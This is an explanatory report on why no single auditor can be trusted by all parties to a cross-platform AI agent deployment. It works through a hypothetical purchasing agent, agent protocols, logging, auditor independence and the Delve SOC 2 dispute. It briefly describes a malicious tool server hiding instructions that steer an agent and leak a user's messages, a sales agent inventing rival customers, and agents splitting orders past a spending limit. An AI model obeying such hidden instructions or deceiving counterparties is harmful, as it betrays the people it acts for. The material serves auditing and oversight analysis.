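# Why no single auditor is trusted by everyone for AI agents that run across platforms, and what can stand in for one

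## What a cross-platform agent is, and what an audit of one must establish

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling software tools or making payments, with little step-by-step supervision. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a repeating cycle in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model. One company may own the model, another the machines and a third the tools. People who have to deal with such an agent want to know whether it will do what its owner claims. For company accounts or electrical goods, they would look to an independent auditor or testing laboratory. The claim at issue is that nobody can audit an agent that depends on several companies in this way today,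 because no auditor can see all the parts while being independent of all the parties and accepted by them all.

### A purchasing agent and the companies behind it

A hypothetical French manufacturer needs 4,000 ball bearings and gives the job to a purchasing agent with a spending limit of €20,000. The agent runs on a US laboratory's model in a third company's cloud. It reads suppliers' catalogues through a tool connection, negotiates the price with a seller's agent, and pays over a payment network.

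| Part | Who controls it | What that organisation can change on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, spending limit, approval rules | The French firm | The goal, the limit, and when a person must approve |
| Model | The US laboratory | How the model behaves, through an update |
| Machines that run the agent's software | The cloud company | The system software and which logs it keeps |
| Tool connection to the catalogues | The catalogue operator | The tools on offer, their descriptions and the data they return |
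| Sales agent | The seller | Everything about that agent, including its model |
| Payment | The payment network | The rules for accepting, blocking and reversing a payment |

Each row describes a platform, meaning a separately controlled environment that an agent depends on or acts in. The deployment is cross-platform because no one organisation controls them all.

A relying party is anyone who uses evidence about an agent to decide whether to deal with it. Before the seller ships, it wants to know that the agent really acts for the French firm and had the authority to place the order. The payment network has to decide whether to let the payment through, and the catalogue operator has to decide whether to let the agent in. An insurer may have to price the firm's losses if the agent goes wrong. The French firm is a relying party too, because its own agent is about to bargain with a stranger's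 agent. These parties have different interests. If a flaw makes the purchasing agent overpay, for example, the seller gains at the firm's expense.

The example is somewhat ahead of ordinary practice. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found mostly agents for internal work, whose output a person or a program can check, and tightly restricted customer-facing agents. They had not yet seen organisations deliberately connect different agents across their business functions. Consumers have moved faster because they don't need a compliance department's permission, and their agents have begun to use companies' services.

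### What the two agent protocols do

Two open protocols could connect the pieces. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an agent to its tools and data. To use a tool, a client in the application that runs the model sends the tool's name ("search") and arguments ("ball bearings, 20 mm") to a server, such as the one in front of the suppliers' catalogues. The server runs the tool and returns the result for the model to read. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls the protocol the de facto standard for such connections. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July.

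A server can label its tools, for instance as read-only, and the agent's software can use these labels to determine when to ask a person for confirmation. But the labels are only hints, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers pointed out in March that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The software must therefore treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a server it already trusts. The protocol doesn't specify how to determine which servers to trust.

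Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, links one agent to another. Each agent has an "agent card", a file that lists what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The purchasing agent fetches the seller's card and sends a message. For anything longer than a quick reply, it gets back a task with an identifier, which it can follow through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed". Ghumare (2026) stresses in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that this design assumes the other agent is opaque. The purchasing agent never sees the seller's tools, memory, model or plan.

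The seller can sign its card. A valid signature proves that nobody has altered the card since the key holder signed it, but deciding whether to do business with the organisation behind the key is a separate matter, as the second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) explains. Payment runs through another protocol beside A2A, and developers instrument each layer separately, so nobody gets an end-to-end record of the purchase by default. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed blockchain registries for agents in *ERC-8004* (2025) because, they said, A2A took trust between the two sides for granted.

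So the French firm's agent can find the seller's agent, talk to it and make a deal without either side learning whether the other is honest, competent or even authorised. Evidence on those points has to come from another source.

### Checks, audits, certificates and attestations

Suppose the seller asks for such evidence. The French firm could test its own agent and send the results, which would be a first-party check. The seller, who will rely on the results, could test the agent itself or hire someone to do it, which would be a second-party check. A third-party check comes from a body that is neither the audited party nor a relying party.

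Some sources use these terms more loosely. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, uses the term "contracted second party" in its *Glossary of Terms* (2024), which emphasizes the contract. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) counts anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party. By that definition, a colleague from another department of the French firm might qualify. The seller, a stranger deciding whether to ship €20,000 worth of bearings, would hardly see that colleague as a third party, so the stricter sense is the useful one here.

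*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of the leading AI developers, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An evaluator might put the purchasing agent through 500 simulated negotiations and report how often it broke its limit, but somebody still has to decide what the result means.

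An auditor assesses a system against stated criteria and gives an opinion on whether it meets them. Here, the criterion might be that the agent never commits more than €20,000 without a person's approval. The auditor would use the simulations but also read the permissions, compare the approval records with the payments, and ask who can change the limit. NTIA reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations, and this report is concerned with third-party audits in the strict sense.

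Certification is a formal statement by a third party that something meets specified requirements. It may be issued at the end of an audit, and it is only as reliable as the examination behind it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for these terms, uses "accreditation" only for the bodies that do the assessing.

"Attestation" has two meanings. *Attestation*, from the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, reproduces the standard's definition, which is issuing a statement that somebody has shown that specified requirements are fulfilled. By that definition, a certificate is a kind of attestation. In computing, and in what follows, an attestation is a signed statement, usually from hardware, of which code and configuration ran. A chip in the cloud company's server could attest that a particular build of the purchasing software was running on Tuesday at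 noon, but the seller still wouldn't know from this whether the build handles money sensibly.

Reid and colleagues identify four governance practices that come under strain when agents interact, and these translate fairly directly into what an audit of the purchasing agent would have to establish. The seller cares most about authorisation, which is whether the agent acted within a mandate from the firm and, if it handed part of the job to another agent, whether the mandate covered that too. Evaluation concerns whether the agent is fit for the task, at the start and for as long as it runs, including when a counterpart tries to manipulate it. Oversight requires that a responsible person can follow what the agent does and step in, which is difficult when two agents exchange offers faster than anyone can read them. Attribution means tracing an outcome back to whoever caused it. If the firm ends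 up with 40,000 bearings, the cause could lie in its own instructions, the model, a misleading catalogue entry or the exchange with the seller's agent, and some failures arise only from the interaction and have no single faulty part.

### What it would take for everyone to trust one auditor

A universally trusted auditor is a single auditor whose opinion every relying party in a deployment accepts and has good reason to accept. The definition requires both because relying parties might accept a shallow audit from a famous auditor or all reject a thorough one from an unknown auditor.

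An audit of a cross-platform agent must meet five requirements. The auditor needs access to the relevant parts, authority to compel evidence, and independence, and the opinion must still be current. These four give the parties good reason to accept the opinion. The fifth is that every relying party does accept it, which depends more on the parties than on the auditor. Any one requirement can fail while the others are met. An auditor must understand agents before any of these requirements matters.

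Access comes first because an auditor's opinion is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Suppose the auditor reads the French firm's instructions and six months of orders, and concludes that the agent buys at fair prices. She has not seen the catalogue server, where a hidden instruction in one tool description has been leading the agent to prefer a certain supplier. The NSA describes a similar demonstration, in which a malicious server's tool descriptions manipulated an agent's software into disclosing a user's WhatsApp messages. Inspecting the tools one at a time may not be enough either. The Model Context Protocol maintainers note that the danger of a tool for searching email depends on what else the agent can do in the same session. The model matters as well. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a company building on somebody else's model is fully credible only if the model,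 or the system around it, has also been audited. The access an auditor needs can range from sending test questions to inspecting the model's internals.

The auditor also needs authority to compel evidence, because voluntary access tends to end when there is something to hide. Suppose an order for €38,000 goes through. The firm blames the model, the laboratory blames the firm's instructions, and the seller maintains that its agent accepted an offer in good faith. The cloud company holds the logs that could settle the matter, but it has no contract with the auditor and declines to hand them over, so the auditor can report only that it asked. According to Brundage and colleagues, access to AI developers' non-public information usually depends on individually negotiated contracts, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Legal powers would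 not help where no records were made, and the NSA found that many implementations of MCP keep only minimal records or none.

The auditor must be independent of every party with a stake in the opinion, which is more demanding than in an ordinary audit with one client. An auditor with no ties to the French firm may still earn most of its income from the US laboratory. The seller would then wonder whether the auditor would have reported a fault in the model. If the same auditor also advised the seller on its sales agent, the French firm would worry that the opinion favored the seller.

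An audit opinion can also become wrong within days. Suppose the auditor signs off on Monday, and on Thursday the laboratory updates its model. The agent begins to accept "final" offers it used to refuse, though the French firm has changed nothing. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks, and want each one to state its assumptions and lapse when they fail. Changes can also be malicious. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use, so an auditor who tested it only once would have passed it.

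An audit can meet every other requirement and still not be accepted. Suppose a French auditor has examined every part of the agent, obtained every record, remained independent of all the companies and checked the agent this morning. The seller is in Brazil, has never heard of the auditor, and has an insurer that recognises only the firms on its own list. The seller rejects the audit, and the order stalls. Whether the refusal is prudent or stubborn, the audit is of no use to the seller. In DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, the British government observes that who provides assurance matters as much to the public as the process, and a foreign company's purchasing department may well feel the same.

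### An auditor for everyone and an auditor for some

In the definition, "every" means every relying party in one deployment, so the auditor does not need the whole world's trust. For the purchasing agent, this narrows the requirement less than it seems to, because the firm will want the agent to approach new sellers, and nobody can list them in advance. An auditor that all current relying parties trust may no longer meet the definition once the agent contacts a new seller.

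An auditor that only some of the parties trust is much easier to find. The French firm and its insurer can agree on one and name it in their contract. If the firm confined its agent to a single marketplace, the operator could name an auditor and require everyone who joins to accept it. Reid and colleagues call this federated governance, where several organisations bind themselves to shared rules. They contrast it with open environments, where there is no central authority and strangers distrust each other by default. The problem largely disappears when one organisation governs every agent in a system, because its authority covers all of them.

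The claim under test is therefore that no single auditor is currently trusted by everyone. Audits that are useful to particular parties are not evidence against it. A single body that met all five requirements for one real deployment would refute it, provided the relying parties included strangers.

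## How much of the agent a single auditor can see

Suppose the French firm hires an auditor to investigate the disputed €38,000 order, which was almost double the purchasing agent's limit, and tells her she can look at anything. The firm can open its own files to her, but it can open a supplier's files only if the supplier has agreed to that in a contract. It can't open the seller's files, because the seller has agreed to nothing except the order.

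### Who holds the records

Every organisation in the deployment keeps records of its own part, or could.

| Part | Records that could exist | What the auditor can get through the firm | What she can't get without the other company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and limits | Past versions, permissions, approvals | Everything the firm saved | Nothing |
| Model | Requests and replies, the laboratory's tests, its history of changes | The firm's copies of requests and replies | The model's internals, its training, unannounced changes |
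| Machines | System and access logs | Logs of the firm's own account | Logs of the cloud company's underlying systems |
| Tool connection | Tool descriptions, calls and results | What the agent's software sent and received | The server's code and what it sent to other customers |
| Sales agent | Its instructions, model, memory and lowest price | The messages it sent to the firm's agent | Everything else |
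| Payment | Amounts, times, parties, reasons for blocking | The firm's own payments | The network's rules for spotting fraud |

With the firm's help, the auditor gets one side of every exchange, which is enough to answer some questions. To find out whether the agent broke its limit, she needs the order, the limit in force at the time and any approval, and the firm should hold all three. She could therefore answer the seller's main question, about authority, without contacting the US laboratory.

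Explaining why the agent overspent is harder. If the firm's software kept a copy of what the catalogue server returned, she can search it for a hidden instruction, but she can't tell who wrote the instruction or whether other customers received it too. If the laboratory changed the model the night before, she may notice that the agent's replies shifted but be unable to tell whether the cause was the new model or a change in the seller's tactics.

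Better contracts would help. The firm could ask the laboratory for notice of changes, the cloud company to keep its logs for a year, and the catalogue operator to archive every version of its tool descriptions. None of this is technically difficult, though a large customer will get such terms more easily than a small one. The sales agent is harder to audit. The firm had no contract with the seller until the two agents made one, and the Agent2Agent protocol is designed to keep a counterpart's instructions and memory hidden. The seller also has a good reason to keep them hidden, since an auditor paid by the buyer could read the agent's instructions and learn the lowest price the seller would take.

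### Records that can settle a question

An auditor who obtains a log may still be unable to judge what the agent did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions for a defensible verdict on an agent's action. The auditor must be able to recover the action, recover its context, decide whether it complied with a stated rule, trace who was responsible, and trust that nobody has altered the record. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other four are met.

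An auditor can easily miss the context of an agent's action. Suppose the log contains an order for €19,500 but omits an attempt at €38,000 that the firm's software blocked a minute earlier. The auditor can't tell whether the order was an ordinary purchase or a retry at an amount below the limit. Nian and colleagues give a similar example with a blocked email and find that current tools rarely record retries, approvals and handovers as distinct phases.

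Their condition on rules has a simple formal version. Let F be the set of fields that an auditor needs to check a rule. If any field in F is missing from the record of every step that could have supplied it, the verdict is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". For the rule that no order above €20,000 may go out without a person's prior approval, F includes the amount, the time of the order, the approver and the time of the approval. If the purchasing manager approves large orders by telephone and nobody writes it down, the firm can store every message the agent sent and the auditor still can't tell whether the €38,000 order broke the rule. Nian and colleagues concede that the result isn't deep, but it does mean that an auditor should check which fields a log contains before she reads it.

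Responsibility becomes harder to trace as agents hand work to each other. In one of the paper's scenarios, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that B chose the add-on while running. When A and B belong to different companies, the missing information may be in a log that the auditor has no right to read, or nobody may have recorded it.

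Nian and colleagues rate the integrity of a record on a four-step scale. At the bottom, anyone with access can edit entries unnoticed. At the second step, an append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. At the third, a hash-chained log stores a digital fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one, so an alteration breaks the chain. At the top, the operator signs entries, and an outsider can verify them without relying on the system that produced them. Of the approaches the paper surveys, only two offer any such cryptographic or tamper-evident protection, and none meets all five conditions. These protections can't correct an entry that was wrong when it was recorded, which matters if the agent writes its own log.

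The paper's scan of six prominent open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, which the paper treats as a lower bound on how often basic prerequisites for an audit are missing. This is indirect evidence of how common these gaps are in working software, because a security flaw isn't the same as a missing record, and the total doesn't show how the flaws are spread across the projects or how many are serious. The scan gives an auditor reason to test the logging software before she believes its logs, but it doesn't establish what share of agents she could audit.

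The other two experiments are more encouraging. The researchers added a layer that checked each of an agent's actions before it ran and wrote a tamper-evident record. The layer added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per action, or less than two seconds for a purchase that takes 200 actions, so the delay is little reason not to keep records. But the layer works only inside software its owner controls. The French firm could use one to record each offer its agent made and each reply it received, but not how the seller's agent arrived at those replies.

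In controlled experiments without the conventional logs, Nian and colleagues still recovered some of the information about who was responsible, though no method can recreate evidence that nobody captured. Partial recovery would help an investigator after a loss, but it would be much less useful to the seller, who needs an answer before shipping.

### What it takes to look inside one developer

The model is the part of the agent that outsiders are least able to examine without its owner's help, and it shows roughly what full access would involve. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, records of governance, staff, and information on how computing power is allocated, with greater access for audits meant to give greater confidence. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express that confidence.

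Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they considered the peak of practice in January 2026, as the baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her, and her conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At AAL-2 she sees more non-public information, so she depends less on the company's statements and can look at risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-3 and AAL-4 she examines the full range of relevant systems and processes and takes progressively less for granted. She can rule out that the company deceived her about something material only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues judged that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

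The levels are meant for one developer. A seller who wanted to rule out deception over the ball bearings would need similar assurance about the cloud company, the catalogue operator and the French firm. A top rating for the laboratory would give the seller little assurance if the catalogue operator had only filled in a questionnaire.

In 2026, outside assessments of developers ranged from reading a report to working on site. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal risk report. The three reviewers, all from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

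METR had far more information when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the time of roughly two and a half full-time employees (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). That is around 27 person-weeks on one question about one company. The team interviewed about fifteen people and went through internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

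Outsiders saw less of the evidence than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they rested on redacted material. Readers still have to trust METR that the redacted evidence supports those conclusions, so when an auditor has deep access, its reputation matters more to the relying party.

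A developer can set the limits of an outside assessment in advance, as OpenAI did with the research non-profit Transluce. Transluce agreed to spend six weeks at the company from early December, examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get privileged access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. But Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives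 the unredacted findings.

Transluce says that this is not comparable to an employee's access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors in November, but notes that they fall short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two reasons for wanting that much access. It argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses risks that arise earlier, while the company is already using the model internally, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every deployment.

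More access would not solve everything. After eleven weeks, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that people are discussing audits of AI developers before the science can fully support them. She argues that companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

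Her objection is weaker for a spending limit, because the firm can state in one line what would count as a breach. It is stronger when the question is whether the model would ever mislead the firm it buys for, because an auditor with full access to the laboratory for a year could still lack an agreed test for that.

### Sound parts and an unsafe whole

Even if competent auditors had all the access they needed and examined every part separately, the combination could still fail. Say the firm now lets its agent restock bearings whenever it finds a good unit price, with the same €20,000 limit on each order. One auditor runs the agent through 500 simulated negotiations, and it never exceeds the limit. Another examines the sales agent and confirms that its quotes are honest and its invoices match what the warehouse ships.

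When the two agents meet, the sales agent offers bearings at €4.75 each if the buyer commits to 40,000. Its warehouse packs them in consignments of 4,000, so it issues ten orders of €19,000 each. The purchasing agent checks that each order is within its limit and accepts all ten. The firm has spent €190,000 without a person approving anything, yet both auditors' findings remain true. The fault arises because the purchasing agent's limit applies to single orders and the sales agent splits the purchase into several.

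A weekly limit on total spending is an easy fix once somebody has thought of it, but neither auditor had reason to. The first auditor's simulated sellers never split an order, and the second auditor saw splitting as ordinary logistics. Testing the agents together would have exposed the problem, but only if someone had known which agents would meet. With 50 purchasing agents and 50 sales agents, 100 audits cover every agent, but there are 2,500 possible pairings, and each new seller adds another 50.

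Tools that pass inspection individually can also combine badly. Suppose one tool reads the firm's budget file and another sends messages only to approved sellers. The agent reads the budget, mentions the €20,000 ceiling in a message to an approved seller, and receives a quote for €19,900. To catch this, an auditor needs a record of both steps in order and a rule about sequences. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids any external call after access to a certain kind of data unless something has cleaned the data first. In this case, the firm's own software is the natural place to keep the record, so an auditor with access only to the firm could check this combination.

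Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge the risk of the whole from one component, so they want auditors to examine a developer's hardware, software and governance together. This works because a developer has one management that can give them access to all three, whereas the French firm and the seller have no common management.

### How long an opinion stays true

Even a careful examination describes a system at a particular date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November but covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That delay may be acceptable in a review of a company's past reasoning, but a review this late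 would be of limited use to sellers who want to know about the agent they are dealing with now.

A purchasing agent has more ways to change than a model does. The laboratory can update the model, as in the earlier example of an agent that began to accept "final" offers. The purchasing manager can add an instruction, such as that delivery by Friday matters more than price. The catalogue operator can add a tool. Changes in memory are the subtlest because nobody has to decide to make them. If the agent keeps notes on past negotiations and one reads "this supplier never goes below €4.90, accept early", it will bargain differently next month even with the same model, instructions and tools.

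Small rates of change add up quickly. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that five things matter (the model, the instructions, the memory, the catalogue's tools and the seller's agent) and each changes at random about once a month, independently of the rest. The first change then comes after six days on average, and the chance that all five are unchanged after two weeks is e^(−14/6), or about one in ten. An auditor who retested every quarter would face about fifteen changes each time. Most would probably be harmless, but she can't know which until she has checked them.

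Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic deep reviews of slow-changing things such as governance, reviews triggered by a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of fast-changing parts. This is sensible for a single developer, and much of it would suit the French firm too. The firm could freeze the instructions between audits, clear the memory after each purchase, and pin the model to a fixed version if the laboratory offers one. Each measure has a drawback. For example, an agent without memory can't learn from earlier deals, and a pinned model misses security fixes.

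A triggered review also depends on someone telling the auditor that something has changed. The firm can tell her when it edits its instructions, but the seller has no duty to tell her when it changes its agent's bargaining strategy, and probably wouldn't want to. She could watch the messages for a shift in behaviour, but the agents might close a dozen deals before she was confident of the shift.

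### One platform or a chain of contracts

A defender of the single auditor could reply that these limits are accidents of how companies have arranged their business, and that one auditor could see everything if one company ran the whole market or every contract carried an audit clause. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives this reply some support. It describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, so that it could assess the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. These four fierce competitors admitted the same outsider within one month, so it is hard to argue that rivals would never agree to share an auditor.

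METR, though, assessed risk from agents inside the developers. It did not follow a transaction from one company to another, and no catalogue operator, outside seller or payment network took part. The pilot shows that an auditor can get access to several companies, but an auditor of the ball-bearing purchase would also have to connect what she found at each one.

A dominant platform would make that much easier. One company might supply the model, the machines, the tools, the marketplace and the payments, and admit only agents that run on its own systems. It could then impose one log format with a field for approvals, archive every version of every tool, and notify the auditor of each change. She could replay the ten split orders from both sides. Here the objection holds for access, and largely for keeping the audit current. But the firm would have less choice, because its agent could no longer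 buy from anyone outside the platform. The auditor would also depend on the platform for everything she saw, and the platform could withdraw her access.

An advantage of the chain of contracts is that nobody needs to own the market. The French firm would require audit rights from the laboratory, the cloud company and the catalogue operator, and each of them would require the same from its own suppliers. Different specialists could share the work, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for cases where one auditing organisation lacks the expertise, although the lead auditor would then be signing for parts she hadn't examined herself. This could work reasonably well with long-standing suppliers. The weak point is bargaining power, and a buyer of bearings should expect less access than Transluce got. Transluce had special expertise and was dealing with a company that had publicly committed to outside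 assessment, but it got six weeks and no right to further access.

Strangers are a harder problem for the chain. The purchasing agent may find a new seller and try to close a deal within five minutes. The two sides could agree on standard audit terms in that time if both agents' software supported them, but nobody could carry out the audit. The seller would need to already have a recent audit of its agent, and the French firm would have to decide whether to believe the auditor.

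## Who appoints, pays and recognises the auditor

The seller could save time by sending the French firm an existing audit of its sales agent. Suppose an audit company in São Paulo signed the report six weeks ago and concluded that the agent quotes honestly. Before relying on it, the French firm would want to know who chose and paid the auditor. In most audit markets, the audited company does both.

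### Why an auditor may go easy on a client

Suppose the auditor discovers that the sales agent sometimes invents a rival customer to hurry buyers along. She may lose the client by reporting this, and would probably avoid that by calling it "persuasive sales language".

In an invented example, the seller pays the auditor €30,000 a year and would normally stay for five years, so the client is worth €150,000 to her. A frank report with a 50% chance of driving the seller away costs her an average of €75,000. A lenient report costs her money only if somebody finds out. With a 2% chance of discovery and a €2 million loss in lawsuits and lost business, the average cost is €40,000, so she loses less by being lenient. That would change if the chance of discovery rose to 20%, which would raise the average cost to €400,000, or if the seller had no say in whether she was hired again.

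Even if all auditors are honest, a company can talk to three and hire the one with the mildest view of what counts as a fault. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) points out that auditors in such a market gain from a reputation for leniency. It cites a study by Strobl and Xia that compared a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

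### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the client loses its influence over the auditor. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. On paper, the scheme had sensible safeguards: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could serve a factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to practise.

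Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study. So many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

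- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

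Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, where the auditors didn't know this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. In the starkest case, dust and soot, they reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit when 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, which would bring the rate of false reports down to about 6%.

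Duflo and colleagues found that some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

The factories also cut pollution in response, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to the research summary. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closure, for readings far above the limit. The state government adopted the reforms in January 2015.

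The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers argue that the parts support each other. Without repeat readings, for example, a factory could still bribe its assigned auditor. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, however often someone checked their readings. The package didn't remove the problem entirely, since auditors under the new system still reported slightly too many readings just below the limit.

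### What carries over to AI agents

AI developers and owners of agents usually choose and pay their auditors too, so the same conflict of interest arises. The remedy transfers best where one organisation can impose it.

Suppose a marketplace admits 200 purchasing agents and wants to audit each one every year at €10,000. If 20% of the audits are repeated at the same price, the total is €2.4 million a year. If the agents place 400,000 orders a year, a charge of €6 per order would cover this, and the marketplace could assign the auditors by lot. The charge would be small on a €19,000 order for bearings but large on an order for a box of paper clips.

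Repeating the measurement is harder for an AI agent than it was in Gujarat, where engineers could return to the same pipe with the same instruments and expect a roughly similar reading. To check the purchasing agent's spending limit, a second auditor could rerun 100 of the 500 simulated negotiations and compare the number of breaches. But at the rates of change in the earlier example, the agent has only about a one in five chance of being the same after ten days. If the two auditors disagreed, the first could blame an update. The auditors would have to test a frozen copy, and the French firm would need the laboratory's help to do that.

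Honesty still has no agreed test, so auditors have no measurement to repeat. A bonus for agreeing might mainly reward two auditors for choosing the same test.

The other big difference is authority. Gujarat's regulator could order every factory to accept an auditor it had not chosen, and could cut off the electricity of one that refused. No regulator has that power over a French buyer, a US laboratory and a Brazilian seller together. Gujarat's regulator also had dozens of certified audit firms to draw from, and far fewer organisations know how to examine a frontier model than know how to sample waste water.

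According to the research paper, its findings may not apply to other sectors or countries. The summary makes a stronger claim, that it is reasonable to expect similar results from suitably adapted reforms elsewhere. The stronger claim seems about right for an agent inside a single marketplace, but nobody is in a position to run the scheme for a purchase between strangers.

### The Delve affair

A more recent dispute concerns SOC 2 reports, in which a licensed US accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. The French firm might well receive one from its catalogue operator. Large customers often ask for one before they buy software. Many suppliers prepare through a compliance platform, which gathers the evidence and may introduce them to an auditor.

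Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, ran such a platform. In January 2026, one of its founders told Inc. that it had more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries. Two months later, an employee of one of those customers, writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the platform gave clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that had never taken place. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, that audit firms then approved the reports without real checks, and that over 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months had gone to one of two firms, Accorp and Gradient.

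The allegations drew on a leaked spreadsheet and the audit reports it exposed. According to Development Corporate, a business blog, the investigation found identical boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors, in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports (99.8%). Auditors often reuse standard wording, though, and a shared mistake shows only that the reports came from the same template. The more serious allegation is that the conclusions were in place before clients had supplied any information, which would mean that no auditor could have reached them by examining the client.

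After Gujarat, the price in DeepDelver's account also deserves attention. DeepDelver's company reportedly bargained Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000 for a SOC 2 report, a second security certificate and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if everything else had been free, $6,000 would pay for the test at just $30 an hour. A low price doesn't prove that nobody did the work, but it gives a buyer reason to ask what the auditor did.

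Delve denied the allegations. Infinity Compliance reported that Delve blamed a targeted cyberattack and misrepresentation of its internal data, and stated, "We have never signed an audit report." Delve said that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final opinions, and that its templates are ordinary aids of the kind that the whole industry uses. It also disputed that it steered customers to particular auditors, saying that customers can choose and that the firms in its network are widely used, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Accorp publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.

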